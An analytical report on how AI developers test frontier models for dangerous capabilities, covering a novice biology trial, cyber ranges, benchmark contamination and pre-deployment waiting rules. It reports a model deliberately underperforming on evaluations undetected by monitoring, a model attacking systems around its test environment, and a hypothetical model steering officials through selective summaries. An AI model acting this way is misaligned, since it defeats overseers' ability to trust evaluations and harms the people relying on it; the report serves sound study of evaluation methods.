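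AI made no significant difference to how many people finished the core tasks. About four people (5.2%) finished them with AI and about five (6.6%) without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and in a later analysis the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably.

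These results are reassuring about the models of that summer, because good answers on paper evidently did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. But so few people finished that the trial could not reliably detect a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference. For an 80% chance, AI would have had to raise the rate to about 22%. Because the trial tested beginners, it also provides little evidence about how much AI would help a trained biologist.

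The results came out in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work ended. By then Anthropic had gone from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. Anthropic described the same problem that month when it announced version 3.0 of its policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies could provide better evidence, but more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

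### How a test expires

Cybersecurity tests are quicker to run, but models have outgrown them just as fast. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for models to attack. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). The institute had hardened this network and had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

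The conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and the institute thought the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating.

A range is most informative as a test when models beat it some of the time. If no model can beat it, that helps a company argue that its model is not yet dangerous. Once the best models always beat it, the results show that they have reached a certain level, but not how far beyond it they are. OpenAI's models went from never beating the hardest range to always beating it in a single generation.

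A test can also stop being useful because a model has already seen the answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data had included information about those flaws, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two undisclosed flaws. The new set will have the same weakness within months, because later models can learn about those 20 flaws too.

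OpenAI also built a test from the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard security problems in a simulated environment and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the fault it knew about, but a model that detected the test would also have attempted no attacks.

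OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released Astra, reported that the model's written reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to do badly in an evaluation on purpose, it could do so without the monitoring detecting it. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall, so the test shows that Astra can hide deliberate failure, not that it usually does. But a low score is weaker evidence of safety if the model could have faked it.

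### Waiting because a model is new

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making newness itself a reason for delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

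David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic could bear the cost of such rules more easily than a small rival, but the waiting period would mostly burden companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

Anthropic is already experimenting with a shorter wait. It will not use a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable until 14 days have passed. The rule applies because the model is new, even if no test result is worrying and no one suspects a particular danger. Amodei's proposed law would be harder to apply because someone would have to decide which models were "much stronger".

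Two weeks is long enough to learn about faults that show up often. For example, OpenAI compared Astra with Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If a model misbehaved in one task in 10,000, independently each time, 54,000 tasks would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one case. Two weeks is far too short for a study like the one with 153 novices, and even 90 days would cover little more than the laboratory work. Waiting produces no information by itself, so a company also has to decide what to examine during that time and what result would extend it.

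Since Astra, OpenAI has made the wait depend on a result by requiring models of that kind to go through an alignment evaluation before staff can use them internally. This avoids waiting without learning anything, but it fails if the evaluation misses the problem. A company could require both a minimum wait and a satisfactory evaluation.

Amodei announced a longer delay together with the 14-day rule. Anthropic put off pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, so that it could improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

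A six-week delay can postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days, partly because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and other companies have not stopped. This estimate does not cover how well prepared Anthropic will be when those capabilities arrive. If the company uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it barely changes the date. The estimate also leaves out the 14-day rule, which could slow progress more if new models come to do most of the research on their successors.

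### One capability without a test

A hypothetical case shows how much these procedures leave to individual judgement. Suppose a model summarises reports for senior health officials, and an employee of the developer worries that the model's selection of true facts could steer the officials' decisions over many months. In the worst case, the officials might overlook the early signs of an epidemic that kills thousands. Each summary would pass an accuracy check, but nobody has a test for their combined effect.

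At OpenAI, staff would first judge the danger against the criteria described in the previous section. They could easily disagree. A dishonest human adviser could have done the same thing in 2021, so the danger may not be new. It also builds up slowly, so officials might be able to correct it in time. Even if staff decided that the danger met all the other criteria, it could not become a Tracked Category, because OpenAI could not measure it. OpenAI could make it a Research Category or leave it out.

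Anthropic would not exclude the danger just because no test exists for it. Staff would ask whether it counted as sabotage by misaligned AI, a threat model that Anthropic expects will eventually apply to AI systems inside governments. But that threat model covers sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, and an epidemic that kills thousands might not qualify. If staff included the danger, the next Risk Report would have to assess it using arguments rather than test results.

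The table marks the points at which someone at each company would have to decide without a rule.

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to examine the worry | No rule; reviews of categories have no set schedule | No rule, but the company must disclose how it chooses threat models |
| Whether the danger is serious enough | No rule for settling disagreements about the criteria | No rule for settling what counts as catastrophic sabotage |
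| What happens because there is no test | Rule: it cannot be a Tracked Category | Rule: if included, the report must assess it anyway |
| When to build a test | No rule; no deadline for a Research Category | No rule |
| How much evidence is enough | No rule | No rule; the argument must satisfy the company's own executives |
| Which safeguards to add | No rule; the listed responses are only "potential" | No rule; the industry-wide recommendations do not bind the company |
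| Whether to release the model | No rule for this danger; the company's leaders decide | No rule; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
| Whether outsiders review the decision | No rule for an untracked capability | Rule: only for a heavily redacted report on a model past the research threshold, or if the trust asks |

The employee's worry would probably get a fuller written answer at Anthropic, if staff there agreed to include it. At OpenAI, it could remain a research question indefinitely. Neither company would have to delay the model because of it. Anthropic's 14-day rule would not help the officials, because it restricts only the company's own capabilities research. OpenAI's evaluation before internal use might also find nothing wrong with a model that never writes a false sentence.

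Either company could settle some of these points without inventing a test, although the answers would still be judgements. It could give one named person 30 days to answer a worry like this in writing, and keep the model from advising governments until that person has answered.
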